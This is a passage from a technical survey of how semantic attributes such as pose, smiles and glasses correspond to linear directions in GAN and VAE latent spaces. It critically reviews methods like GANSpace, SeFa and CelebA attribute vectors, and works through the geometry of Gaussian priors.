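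Härkönen and colleagues compared principal components with random directions in a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. Fixing the coordinates along the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the cat's pose and the camera angle roughly constant, while the cat's appearance and the background changed. Randomising only the first eight did the opposite. With eight random perpendicular directions, fixing the coordinates preserved almost nothing and randomising them changed almost nothing. Part of this contrast is expected, because eight random directions out of 512 carry on average only 1.6 per cent of the variance. But variance alone doesn't explain why the leading components affect pose rather than coat colour, so the separation is evidence of structure in the generator.

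Many of the cleanest GANSpace edits also depend on choosing which layers to change. StyleGAN normally sends the same w to every layer, but an editor can change only the copies that go to some of them. When Härkönen and colleagues applied the second face component to only the first three layers, it turned the head with much less change to gender and identity than when applied to every layer. Such an edit is a direction in a larger space that contains a separate copy of w for each layer, so it supports a weaker claim about W space itself.

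### When attributes are not at right angles

PCA and SeFa both return perpendicular directions, but the directions for different attributes need not be perpendicular. In Progressive GAN, the age and gender directions found using labels had a cosine of 0.49, so no set of perpendicular directions can contain both.

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on that generator by scoring 2,000 images before and after each edit. The two methods performed about equally well on pose, raising the score by 0.51 with SeFa and 0.53 with InterFaceGAN, and on gender, raising it by 0.55 and 0.59. For age, SeFa's best direction raised the score by 0.34 and InterFaceGAN's by 0.50. SeFa had no separate direction for eyeglasses. Its entries for glasses and gender are identical, and this one direction raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou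 attribute this to glasses being too small a variation to meet SeFa's objective, so ranking directions by size can miss a real direction that labels would find.

*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) found that many of GANSpace's edits were highly entangled. Palaev and colleagues replaced PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components instead of perpendicular ones with large variance. In StyleGAN2, the edits looked cleaner with 100 components, and they found directions for weight, brightness and background that they had not found with PCA. In a smaller GAN, the improvement was slight. Their only numerical test measured how closely a set of edited images resembled the originals, which is weak support because a direction that changed nothing would get the best score.

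### Choosing the transformation first

With GANSpace and SeFa, someone has to inspect the images afterwards to work out what each direction does. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also tried choosing a shift or zoom first and computing its direction from the weights.

This is possible because the first layer's output in BigGAN is already a coarse picture, a grid of 4 by 4 cells. Let P be the matrix that transforms the grid, for example by moving every cell one place to the right, which is a quarter of the image's width. The aim is to find a vector q such that adding q to a code has nearly the same effect on the grid as P:

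A(z + q) + b ≈ P(Az + b)

A diagonal matrix D controls how much each entry of the grid counts. For a shift to the right, it gives zero weight to the leftmost column, which has no neighbour to copy from. Since the codes average to zero, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

E‖D(I − P)Az‖² + ‖D(Aq + (I − P)b)‖²

Only the second part contains q, and ordinary least squares gives

q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹AᵀD²(P − I)b

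The bias b is the grid that the layer produces for the average code, z = 0, so the vector q shifts the average layout. The first part of the error comes from what is specific to each code, and q does not affect it. A fixed direction can therefore only approximate a shift of the grid, and the later layers determine whether the approximation is good enough in the image.

To check this, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues used an object detector to measure the position and size of objects in 30,000 images from each of 100 randomly chosen categories. The shifts and zooms were similar to those from *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), which found each direction by optimising through the generator for about 40 minutes. The formula is roughly 10,000 times faster.

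This experiment answers the objection about labels better than the ranked lists do, because the transformation was specified in advance, the direction was computed without images, and a detector measured the result. But the formula applies only to simple geometric changes, since no matrix P is known for a smile. Even zooming had side effects: enlarging an off-centre dog also moved it towards the middle, where most of BigGAN's large dogs appear. Long straight steps distorted the images, and the same study proposed curved paths to avoid this.

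### How many directions can people interpret?

Härkönen and colleagues explored the components with sliders, chose combinations of component and layers, and named the useful ones by hand. An 18-layer StyleGAN2 has 171 runs of consecutive layers, so 512 components give more than 87,000 candidate edits. They do not count how many of their directions people could interpret, so the published examples show that clean edits exist, but not how common they are. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also give no count, and chose to show only directions with the same effect in every category.

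Shen and Zhou had ten annotators judge the top 50 directions from each of three groups of layers in five StyleGAN generators, 750 directions in all. Across the three groups, 401 directions probably had an obvious effect on the images and 323, or 43 per cent of all those examined, had a meaningful one. The table's caption assigns the larger number to the meaningful directions, but this appears to be a slip, because a direction can hardly be meaningful to a viewer without an obvious effect. In the bottom layers, which control features such as the rotation of a car, only 61 of 250 directions had an obvious effect, but 60 of those were meaningful.

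Without a comparison with random directions, it is hard to know whether 43 per cent is high. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, included one. Their method trains a set of K directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, while the generator stays fixed:

1. Draw a Gaussian code z, pick one of the K directions at random, and draw a step size ε between −6 and 6.
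2. Generate one image from z and another from z shifted by ε along the chosen direction.
3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which predicts which direction produced the change and how large ε was.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions together to reduce the errors in both predictions.

Directions that each mix several changes are hard to distinguish, so training should make them more distinct. Early in training on handwritten digits, one direction changed both the digit and its stroke thickness, but by the end it changed only the thickness. Predicting ε prevents a direction from turning every image into the same picture. The directions must have length 1 but need not be perpendicular, which is why *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) adopted the method.

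Voynov and Babenko then asked eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision to look at each direction's effect on ten random codes. A direction counted as interpretable if its effect was consistent across the codes and involved a single factor that was easy to interpret. The table gives the average share of directions that met both conditions.

| Generator | Random directions | Coordinate axes | Trained directions |
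|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Progressive GAN, celebrity faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In absolute numbers, the trained directions come to about 30 of 64 for digits, 33 of 128 for anime faces, 60 of 200 for Progressive GAN and 83 of 120 for BigGAN. Larger sets often contained duplicates, so these are not counts of distinct attributes.

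Trained directions were clearly more interpretable than random ones for digits and anime faces, but there was almost no difference for Progressive GAN. This is surprising because InterFaceGAN's labelled directions worked well in that generator. One explanation is that many directions in a face generator visibly change something nameable, such as pose or gender. If so, a high rate of interpretable directions is weak evidence that the directions themselves are special, and the same caution applies to SeFa's 43 per cent.

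The BigGAN row is also odd because the coordinate axes did nearly as well as the trained directions. The architecture can favour the axes, even though the Gaussian prior cannot. The 128 by 128 pixel version of BigGAN splits the code into chunks and sends each to a different level of the generator, so a single coordinate acts at one level, whereas a random direction acts at all of them. This would fit what assessors saw. Of the interpretable axes, 83 per cent affected colour or texture, while 84 per cent of the interpretable random directions affected geometry, always as a zoom.

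Directions that a network can tell apart need not be interpretable to a person, though the method treats the two properties as related. For anime faces, the reconstructor identified random directions with 85 per cent accuracy, but the assessors found none of them interpretable.

Voynov and Babenko found a BigGAN direction that removed the background, an effect they had not been looking for. Adding this vector turned the background white and left the main object in place, so the white pixels could be used to outline the object automatically. A network trained on these outlines located the main objects in real photographs with an average error of 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with other methods that used only category labels. This tested the direction's consistency on a large scale, because the training could succeed only if one fixed vector worked across many images.

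### Turning descriptions into directions

Researchers who name directions after seeing the results may also choose names to fit those results. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, point out that only a handful of GANSpace's directions have labels, and that its creators added them all afterwards. Schwettmann's team instead collected descriptions from crowdworkers and tested the resulting directions on other images.

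They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places and computed 20 directions for each of 64 random codes. Most of the directions were chosen to change the features in one layer as little as possible, to keep each edit limited. They applied the resulting 1,280 directions to cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets, and asked workers to describe the change in each pair of images, which gave 5,120 descriptions. One cottage edit added snow, turned the sky electric blue and made the scene look colder. After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

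Most descriptions mention several changes, so the next step was to find a vector for each word. Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the vectors add, so that the direction for "tall red building" is approximately the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". Let X be a table with one row per description and one column per word, containing 1 where the word occurs and 0 elsewhere. Let Y contain the latent direction behind each description. The word vectors are the rows of the matrix E that minimises

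‖XE − Y‖² + λ‖E‖²

The second term keeps the vectors short, so rare words do not get extreme ones. The solution is E = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with λ set to 100. A word's vector is roughly the average of the directions people described with it, corrected for the other words in the same descriptions.

This regression is fitted to labels, so it will produce a vector for every word, and the original objection applies again. The study adds a test with new images and new judgements. Participants saw an image and four edited versions of it, and had to pick the version that matched a given word. With new codes from the same category of scene, they were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and did better than chance for 94 per cent of the concepts. Among the most frequent words, attributes such as colours were easiest to recognise, at 79 per cent, followed by objects at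 64 per cent and geometry at 47 per cent. In kitchens, everyone recognised "red" and "blue", but accuracy was only 13 per cent for "wall", "table" and "angle".

Vectors learned from one category transferred less well to another, with accuracy falling to 39 per cent. That is above chance but well short of the "majority of the time" that Schwettmann and colleagues claim. Some transfers worked, such as adding snow to a market, even though Schwettmann and colleagues report that the training images of markets contained no snow. Härkönen and colleagues saw a similar limit in a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. A zoom component worked in every category they tried, but a component that made images bluer could mean winter in one category and night in another.

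The regression assumes that directions can be combined, and Schwettmann and colleagues also tested this. They averaged the vectors for two concepts, a and b, and asked participants to find the image that contained both. The other images combined a with c, b with d, and c with d. Participants chose correctly 44 per cent of the time, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose an image that contained one of the two concepts. They did about as well on pairs of concepts that had never occurred together in a description as on pairs that had.

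This result is weaker than the comparison with 25 per cent chance suggests, because someone who recognised only concept a would have two candidates left and be right half the time. If, as a rough model, people either recognise a concept or guess, the 66 per cent accuracy for single concepts implies that they recognised one 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy on combinations would then be about 60 per cent if both concepts stayed as recognisable together as they were alone, and about 39 per cent if one did and the other became unrecognisable. The observed 44 per cent is closer to the second figure. Averaging the vectors may explain some of the loss, because it halves the step along each one.

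The same study gives another reason for caution about unsupervised directions. Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten descriptions for each of 600 GANSpace directions, 600 random directions and 600 of their own. Descriptions of the GANSpace directions agreed less with each other than descriptions of the random ones, in both wording and meaning. Descriptions of the team's own directions agreed least in wording but most in meaning, scoring 0.393 on a language-model measure, against 0.375 for random directions and 0.343 for GANSpace.

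Some combinations of edits fail because the generator can't produce the result. Härkönen and colleagues found that several edits combined well in StyleGAN2, but that a "masculine" edit and an "adult" edit worked in every combination except a masculine child. Their "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and make-up edits did little to male faces. These cases violate the assumption behind linear steering that a fixed vector has the same effect on every starting face. Härkönen and colleagues suspect that these limits come from the training photographs.

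## Do VAEs have attribute directions too?

To find an attribute direction in a GAN, researchers usually generate images and then label them. With a VAE, they can start from photographs that people have already labelled, because the encoder gives each photograph a code. The simplest way to get a direction is then to subtract the average code of photographs without the attribute from the average code of photographs with it.

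Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, did this with CelebA, whose 202,599 photographs each have yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. They trained a model on the images alone, encoded every photograph and computed an attribute vector for each label:

v = (mean code of photographs with the attribute) − (mean code of photographs without it)

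Adding v to another face's code and decoding the result should give that face the attribute. The method is the same as DCGAN's smile arithmetic, but it averages thousands of codes instead of three, so most chance differences between faces cancel out. Traits that regularly occur with the attribute remain in v, as Larsen and colleagues warned for pairs such as heavy make-up and lipstick.

### How a second attribute leaks into the vector

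White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, found such a leak in the smile vector computed from CelebA. Smiling men make up 17% of the photographs, smiling women 31%, unsmiling men 25% and unsmiling women 27%. Men are therefore 17/48, or 35%, of the smiling group and 25/52, or 48%, of the unsmiling group. Suppose a code has two coordinates, the first 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, the second 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The mean code is (1, 0.35) for smiling faces and (0, 0.48) for unsmiling ones, and the difference is (1, −0.13). Subtracting this vector removes the smile but also makes the face slightly more male. White noticed the effect in an online service that added smiles to photographs and removed them.

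The unintended change is much larger for open mouths. The mouth is open in 75 per cent of smiling faces and 23 per cent of unsmiling ones, so adding a full smile also adds 0.52 of the change from a closed mouth to an open one.

White's remedy was to copy photographs from the smaller groups until the data were balanced. If half of the smiling faces and half of the non-smiling faces are men, the mean codes are (1, ½) and (0, ½), and the difference is (1, 0). Computing one smile vector for men and another for women, then averaging the two, would also work. In White's published example, the balanced vector removed a smile without making the face more male.

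Balancing also works in the earlier example, where age is z₁ + z₂ and glasses appear when z₂ is positive. Under a Gaussian prior, the unbalanced mean difference points along (0, 1), so adding it also ages the face. If the groups with and without glasses have the same average age, the coordinates of the mean difference add up to zero. It then points along (−1, 1), so adding it changes the glasses without changing the age.

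The unbalanced vector matches the classifier's weights here because the coordinates are independent and have equal variance. In general, the mean difference is proportional to the covariance between the code and the label, while a least-squares read-out multiplies that covariance by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the codes' covariance matrix. In a GAN with a standard Gaussian prior, Σ is the identity, so both methods give the same direction. A VAE's aggregate posterior can have a different Σ, so the mean difference and the least-squares weights may point in different directions even without leaks.

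Balancing works only for attributes that someone has labelled. White tried to sharpen images by subtracting a vector made from CelebA's "blurry" label, but the images also became brighter, apparently because annotators tended to label dark photographs as blurry. CelebA has no brightness label to balance against, so White blurred a large set of photographs with a filter, encoded both versions and took the difference between their means. Every face appears in both groups, so everything except the blur cancels, and the new vector sharpened images without brightening them. This is the cleanest of these designs, but it works only for attributes that a program can add to a photograph.

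### What the CelebA experiments measured

Larsen and colleagues showed the effect of their vectors only in pictures. Added bangs matched the colour and texture of the original hair, and being male was correlated with having a moustache. Their published attribute scores come from a different experiment, in which the models received the desired attributes as an extra input and a separate network predicted the attributes of the generated faces. For the best of ten samples, the cosine similarity between the predicted and requested attributes was 0.903 for a VAE, 0.889 for a GAN and 0.911 for their VAE-GAN hybrid, compared with 0.919 for real photographs. Because the labels were inputs, these scores don't show whether a model trained without labels has attribute directions.

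Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, computed vectors for glasses and smiles, each from 1,000 photographs with the attribute and 1,000 without. They added these vectors to 100-dimensional codes in steps of a tenth and reported, again judging from pictures, that the rest of the face stayed the same. They also compared the vectors for 13 attributes and found that "attractive" correlated positively with make-up and negatively with "male", which they took as agreement with human understanding. But they did not balance the samples for the other attributes, so the vectors would correlate to some extent even if the code stored each attribute at right angles to the others.

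The measured results are for predicting a face's attributes from its code. White took the dot product of each code with an attribute vector and classified the face by whether the result passed a threshold. Average accuracy over the 40 attributes was 86 per cent for a VAE and 84 per cent for a GAN with an encoder. Hou and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on about 180,000 codes and tested them on 20,000 others, reaching 87.0 and 88.7 per cent accuracy with two versions of their VAE.

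As with eyeglasses in Progressive GAN, rare attributes make these averages look better than they are. All four models were 98 per cent accurate for baldness, which is no better than never answering "bald" if 2 per cent of the people are bald. The informative attributes are those that divide the photographs nearly in half. White's counts give the accuracy of always choosing the commoner answer for three of them:

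| Attribute | Always the commoner answer | White, VAE | White, GAN | Hou and colleagues, two VAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 52 | 87 | 68 | 87 and 91 |
| Male | 58 | 81 | 80 | 90 and 95 |
| Mouth open | 52 | 78 | 67 | 80 and 88 |

All three are well above the baseline, so these attributes are linearly decodable from VAE codes. White's figures are more impressive because that classifier uses only two averages and a threshold. Later work on diffusion autoencoders, which pair an encoder with a different kind of decoder, measured the probability that a random face with the attribute scores higher than a random face without it. An attribute's rarity does not inflate this measure. In *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025), linear classifiers averaged 0.92 to 0.93 over the 40 attributes, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

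The only evidence for steering is pictures. None of the three studies measured how much a smile changed per unit step, or whether it changed equally on every face. There is even less evidence that directions can be combined. White's main example is a grid, made with the balanced vectors, in which one face smiles more along one axis and opens its mouth more along the other. None of the studies tested disentanglement, and an attribute vector generally has non-zero entries in every coordinate.

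### Do blurry reconstructions matter?

Plain VAEs produce blurry images because training on pixel-by-pixel error favours a soft-edged average of all the images that fit a code. Larsen and colleagues found that their plain VAE rendered the front of the face sharply but blurred everything further out, where the photographs did not line up. Hou and colleagues found that their plain VAE rarely produced clear eyes or noses.

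Blur does little harm to the decoding results, because the classifiers use the latent code, not the reconstruction. It matters more for steering. If a decoder can't render wrinkles or skin texture, the image won't show an edit's unintended effects on them, which makes it easier to claim that the rest of the face stayed the same.

Larsen and Hou avoided much of the blur by replacing the pixel error. Larsen's hybrid compares the images' features in a GAN's discriminator and uses the GAN's generator as its decoder. Hou's model compares their features in VGG, a network trained to classify photographs, so some of the useful structure in its codes may come from VGG. Their sharper pictures are therefore evidence about modified VAEs. White's classification figures come from a VAE without such an addition, so they are better evidence that the ordinary VAE objective is enough for linear decoding.

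### Carrying codes from one model to another

If attribute directions reflect the data more than the training method, separately trained models should arrange their codes in similar ways. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, tested this on faces. They trained three models five times each: a basic VAE and a basic GAN, both with 64-number codes, and a more advanced Split-VAE with 150-number codes. The GAN had no encoder, so they trained one to recover an image's code. They encoded the same photographs with two models, fitted a linear map from one set of codes to the other by least squares, and decoded the mapped codes with the second model. About 150 well-chosen photographs were enough to fit a map.

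The table gives the mean squared difference between the original photographs and the decoded images, alongside each decoder's error with its own encoder.

| Codes from | Decoded by | Error after the linear map | Decoder with its own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | VAE, trained again | 0.0103 | 0.0073 |
| VAE | Split-VAE | 0.0105 | 0.0035 |
| VAE | GAN | 0.0339 | 0.0284 |
| Split-VAE | GAN | 0.0388 | 0.0284 |
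| GAN | VAE | 0.0254 | 0.0073 |
| GAN | GAN, trained again | 0.0335 | 0.0284 |

Asperti and Tonelli compare these errors with 0.116, the average for two random CelebA photographs. A harder baseline is the error from always outputting the average face, which is half as large, 0.058. The map between two VAEs removes 82 per cent of this baseline error, while the maps from VAEs to the GAN remove only 33 to 42 per cent. Reconstructing images with the GAN's own encoder removes only 51 per cent, so most of the loss comes from inverting the GAN rather than from the linear map.

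The codes match less well than the images. For coordinates with a variance of 1, always guessing the mean gives an error of 1. The error of the map from VAE to GAN was 0.49, and from VAE to Split-VAE it was 0.72. The images match better because reconstruction depends mostly on a few coordinates. In the Split-VAE, 20 of the 150 coordinates account for about 75 per cent of the improvement in reconstruction. The linear maps therefore preserve pose, colours and background, but lose much of the rest.

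This result is still surprising, because neither training objective requires it and two models could have arranged the same faces quite differently. The success of a linear map suggests that the data and the networks tend to produce similar layouts.

A linear map between two models' latent spaces does not show that single attributes are directions in either model. If an exact linear map A connects the models, a smile direction v in the first becomes Av in the second, so either both have one or neither does. In the earlier example of a mouth whose curvature is z₁·e^(z₂), no fixed vector changes the curvature by the same amount from every starting point. If a second model's codes were a rotated copy of the first's, it would have no such vector either, even though the map between the two models would be linear.

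Asperti and Tonelli's claim that GANs and VAEs "share the same space" also depends on the choice of space. For StyleGAN, they mapped W to the Split-VAE's space, with an image error of 0.014 relative to the Split-VAE's own reconstructions. They did not expect a linear map from Z, the Gaussian space that corresponds to the basic GAN's codes, because eight network layers lie between Z and W.

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with more kinds of model and a control, an encoder that assigns each photograph an arbitrary Gaussian code. When they linked encoders to other models' decoders, their VAE's encoder did barely better than this random one, which they attribute to the VAE discarding too much information. The encoders of a normalizing flow, which is an invertible generative model, and of a VQ-VAE, which rounds its codes to entries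 in a learned list, transferred well. Convincing pictures are weak evidence in this kind of test, because a strong GAN produces a plausible face from almost any code.

Linear classifiers did read some attributes from the VAE's codes. On test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, their accuracy was about 80 per cent for "male" and "heavy make-up" in the VAE, the VQ-VAE and the flow. Predictions for these two attributes also agreed best after mapping. *The Universal Normal Embedding* (Tasker, Betser and colleagues, 2026) cites linear maps of this kind as evidence that one Gaussian space underlies many models.

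### The autoencoders inside latent diffusion models

VAEs are still widely used as components of latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX. The VAE compresses images into codes, and a second network generates new codes by removing noise step by step. Each code is a grid, which in Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder has four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, or 4,096 for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. If a face moves sideways in the image, it is encoded in different cells, so a fixed vector for "glasses" can work only if the eyes are always in the same place.

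Linear classifiers recover little about what such a code depicts. In *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026), they identified the correct ImageNet category from Stable Diffusion's codes at most 5 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, and accuracy reached 63 per cent with a variant trained with "latent alignment". *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) also reports "very low linear separability" for Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder.

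Results are better for face attributes, probably because CelebA's faces are aligned. In *Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Semantic-Disentangled VAE*, Page, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored linear classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On CelebA, an ordinary VAE trained on ImageNet scored 0.62. Their own VAE, which they fine-tuned so that its codes predict a pretrained vision network's features, scored 0.66. On the clothing attributes of DeepFashion, the two VAEs scored only 0.08 and 0.14.

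Across six autoencoders, those with more linearly decodable clothing attributes also generated better images, with a correlation of −0.96 between attribute recall and an image-quality measure on which lower is better. Page and colleagues call this decodability "semantic disentanglement", but their classifiers do not test whether each attribute has its own coordinate.

Colour is encoded far more simply. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) encoded 400 single-colour images with FLUX's autoencoder and found that three principal components accounted for all the variance. Lightness runs along one axis. In the plane of the other two, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. Three other recent autoencoders have a similar layout.

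Lightness is thus a direction, but hue is not. Suppose red lies at (1, 0) in that plane. Adding (1, 0) to red makes it more saturated, adding it to the opposite hue at (−1, 0) gives grey, and adding it to a hue at (0, 1) turns the hue by 45 degrees. As with the Othello board, whether a feature is linear depends on how we define it. How far a colour lies towards red is linear in this plane, even though hue itself is an angle.

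*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) measured linearity without choosing any attribute, by replacing the encoder and decoder with linear approximations. On average, these explained about 65 per cent of the networks' behaviour. That figure isn't the share of attributes that have directions. A linear decoder can brighten an image or fade in a fixed pattern of pixels, but it can't turn a head, so a highly linear VAE could still lack a pose direction.

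Developers who need linear codes can also train for them. *Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization* (2025) describes an audio decoder trained on scaled and summed codes, with recordings scaled and summed in the same way as targets. The aim was for the sum of two sounds' codes to decode to their mixture, the kind of additivity Millidge's readers had imagined for images of two objects.

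## What does a Gaussian prior do to linear features?

That audio decoder was trained for linearity because the ordinary objectives don't reward it. But the standard Gaussian prior, which most of the GANs and VAEs above share, already restricts linear features. If an attribute corresponds to a direction, the prior determines the distribution of its values and how often it can occur with other attributes. Some datasets don't fit these restrictions, so a generator trained on them has to either encode attributes along curves instead of straight lines or produce images unlike any in the data.

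### Three facts about Gaussian codes

The standard Gaussian in d dimensions, written N(0, I), has the density

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2)

where ‖z‖ is the norm, or length, of z. The density depends only on the norm, and a rotation Q leaves norms unchanged, so Qz has the same distribution as z. The earlier 45-degree rotation of a square's position and size was one case, and the same holds for any rotation in any number of dimensions. This symmetry is also the basis of a theorem about the limits of unsupervised disentanglement.

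Other priors have preferred axes. DCGAN's uniform prior fills a cube, whose faces and corners distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, lists several alternatives to the Gaussian. One sets each coordinate to 0 or 1, since a factor of variation might be either present or absent. Another replaces the negative values of a Gaussian with zero, so each coordinate is inactive half the time and otherwise varies in strength. The main BigGAN experiments still used N(0, I).

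The second fact is that the projection of z onto any direction follows N(0, 1). If n is a vector of length 1, then n·z = Σ nᵢzᵢ is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance Σ nᵢ² = 1. This gives the exact distribution of codes' distances from any linear boundary. For a boundary through the origin, about 6 codes in 10 million lie more than 5 units away, which confirms the figure of fewer than one in a million that Shen and colleagues gave for Progressive GAN. The inequality they prove is much looser. At 512 dimensions, it guarantees at best that 96 per cent of codes lie within 5 units of the boundary.

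An attribute that is exactly linear, with value λn·z + b, must therefore have a Gaussian distribution in the generated images, but many attributes don't. Suppose a white square is equally likely to appear anywhere between the left and right edges of a picture. A generator can still order the positions along one direction n, but it has to place the square a fraction Φ(n·z) of the way across, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The step from n·z = 0 to 1 then moves the square across 34 per cent of the range, the next step 14 per cent and the one after that 2 per cent. A straight line still accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in position, so a close linear fit, like the 92 per cent that Nitzan and colleagues found for yaw, is compatible with noticeable curvature towards the ends.

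Third, norms hardly vary. The squared norm is a sum of d terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and variance 2d. At d = 512, a typical norm is √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The density is highest at the origin, but practically no codes fall near it because the volume there is so small.

### Why interpolation follows a sphere

Two independent codes of 512 numbers are almost at right angles. Each coordinate of their midpoint has variance ½, so the midpoint's norm is about √256 = 16, nine standard deviations below the usual norm. The generator has had almost no training on codes with such a small norm. White gave the same calculation for 100 dimensions, where the norm drops from 10 to 7, and showed DCGAN interpolations with poor images in the middle.

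White's remedy was spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which follows an arc instead of a chord:

slerp(z₁, z₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) z₁ + sin(tθ) z₂] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the codes and t runs from 0 to 1. For codes at right angles, both weights at the midpoint are 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the norm stays at 22.6. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that slerp preserves the Gaussian distribution only in the limit of many dimensions. According to *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024), slerp has become the standard method in newer models too, but is difficult to extend to operations other than interpolation. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) uses arcs in training as well. Its image generator learns to move codes across a sphere of radius √d, because the decoder is less sensitive to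 changes in a code's length than in its direction.

A VAE's prior does not guarantee that encoded photographs have the norms typical of samples from that prior. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) encoded photographs of animal faces as 1,024 numbers each and found squared norms concentrated around 1,024. This is weak evidence that the codes are Gaussian, because many other distributions whose coordinates have an average square of 1 and depend little on one another would give the same result.

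Edits of ordinary size along a straight direction hardly change the norm, so the shortage of short codes is not a problem for them. If n·z = 0, then ‖z + αn‖² = ‖z‖² + α². A step of 3 units lengthens a typical code from 22.6 to 22.8, well within the normal range. A step of 10 units gives a norm of 24.7, which is three standard deviations above the average, but it puts the projection onto n ten standard deviations from its average. Long edits therefore produce unusual codes mainly because they move so far in one direction.

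Slerp can also make a linear attribute look nonlinear, so uneven changes along an arc do not show that an attribute lacks a direction. Suppose two faces both smile slightly, with n·z = 1, and their codes are at right angles. Halfway along the arc between them, n·z is 0.707 + 0.707 ≈ 1.41, so the smile broadens and then narrows. On the straight line, n·z would stay at 1.

### How often attributes occur, alone and together

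A yes-or-no attribute with a straight boundary is present on one side of a hyperplane, where n·z > t for some threshold t. Because n·z follows N(0, 1), the attribute's frequency is 1 − Φ(t), so the frequency determines t. The threshold is 0 for an attribute found in half the images, 1.64 for one found in 5 per cent, and 3.09 for one found in 0.1 per cent. A high threshold can therefore make a binary attribute rare without a coordinate that is usually zero.

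The codes for a rare attribute lie closer to its threshold than those for a common one. For an attribute found in half the images, the codes that have it lie 0.80 units past the threshold on average, and 8 per cent of them are within 0.1 units of it. For an attribute found in 5 per cent of images, the average falls to 0.42 units, and 19 per cent are within 0.1. If the generator makes an attribute such as glasses appear gradually near the threshold, a larger share of the images with that attribute will show it half formed when it is rare.

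The frequency with which two attributes occur together depends on the angle θ between their directions. For two balanced attributes, each present in half the images, only the part of z in the plane of the two directions matters. By rotation invariance, that part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. Each attribute covers 180 degrees, and the two ranges overlap by 180° − θ. With θ in radians, the probability that both are present is

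(π − θ)/2π = ¼ + arcsin(cos θ)/2π

This is ¼ at 90 degrees, the same as for independent attributes. It rises to ⅓ at 60 degrees and falls to ⅙ at 120 degrees.

One can also calculate the angle from the data. In White's counts for CelebA, 48 per cent of the faces smile and 48 per cent have open mouths, so both attributes are nearly balanced. The two labels agree (both present or both absent) for 76 per cent of the photographs. Two balanced half-spaces whose directions are separated by an angle θ agree with probability 1 − θ/180°, which gives an angle of about 43 degrees. A GAN with straight boundaries for both attributes can reproduce CelebA's frequencies only if the directions are about that close. Perpendicular directions would make the labels agree half the time, so correlated attributes cannot have perpendicular directions in a Gaussian space unless their boundaries bend.

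This calculation also helps explain why Shen and colleagues found correlations between attribute scores in Progressive GAN that were slightly lower than the cosines between the attributes' directions. For age and gender, the correlation was 0.42 and the cosine was 0.49. If the scores were yes-or-no labels for balanced attributes, a cosine of 0.49 would give a correlation of only 0.33. A classifier whose scores level off for obviously old or obviously young faces would give a correlation between 0.33 and 0.49, so the small discrepancy need not mean that the boundaries are curved.

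### When a combination is missing from the data

Suppose a training set contains men with short hair and women with hair of any length, but no men with long hair. Let the unit vectors n₁ and n₂ be the directions for "male" and "long hair". Unless the two are exactly opposite, n₁ + n₂ has a positive dot product with both, so a code far enough along n₁ + n₂ will pass both thresholds, however high they are. The Gaussian prior must therefore give a probability above zero to codes that generate long-haired men.

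Increasing the angle between the directions shrinks this region but distorts the frequencies of other combinations. If each attribute appears in half the images, the prior makes "both" and "neither" equally common, because z and −z are equally likely. Reducing long-haired men to 1 per cent takes an angle of 176 degrees and also reduces short-haired women to 1 per cent. The overlap is easier to ignore when both attributes are rare. If each appears in 5 per cent of images and their directions are 120 degrees apart, fewer than 1 image in 2,000 has both.

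Exactly opposite directions are an exception, because they put long-haired women at one end of a line, men at the other and short-haired women in between, with two parallel boundaries and no overlap. But gender and hair length then share one direction, so shortening a woman's hair also moves her code closer to the men's. This arrangement doesn't work for three mutually exclusive attributes, such as black, brown and blond hair. If brown and blond were both exactly opposite to black, they would share a direction and overlap.

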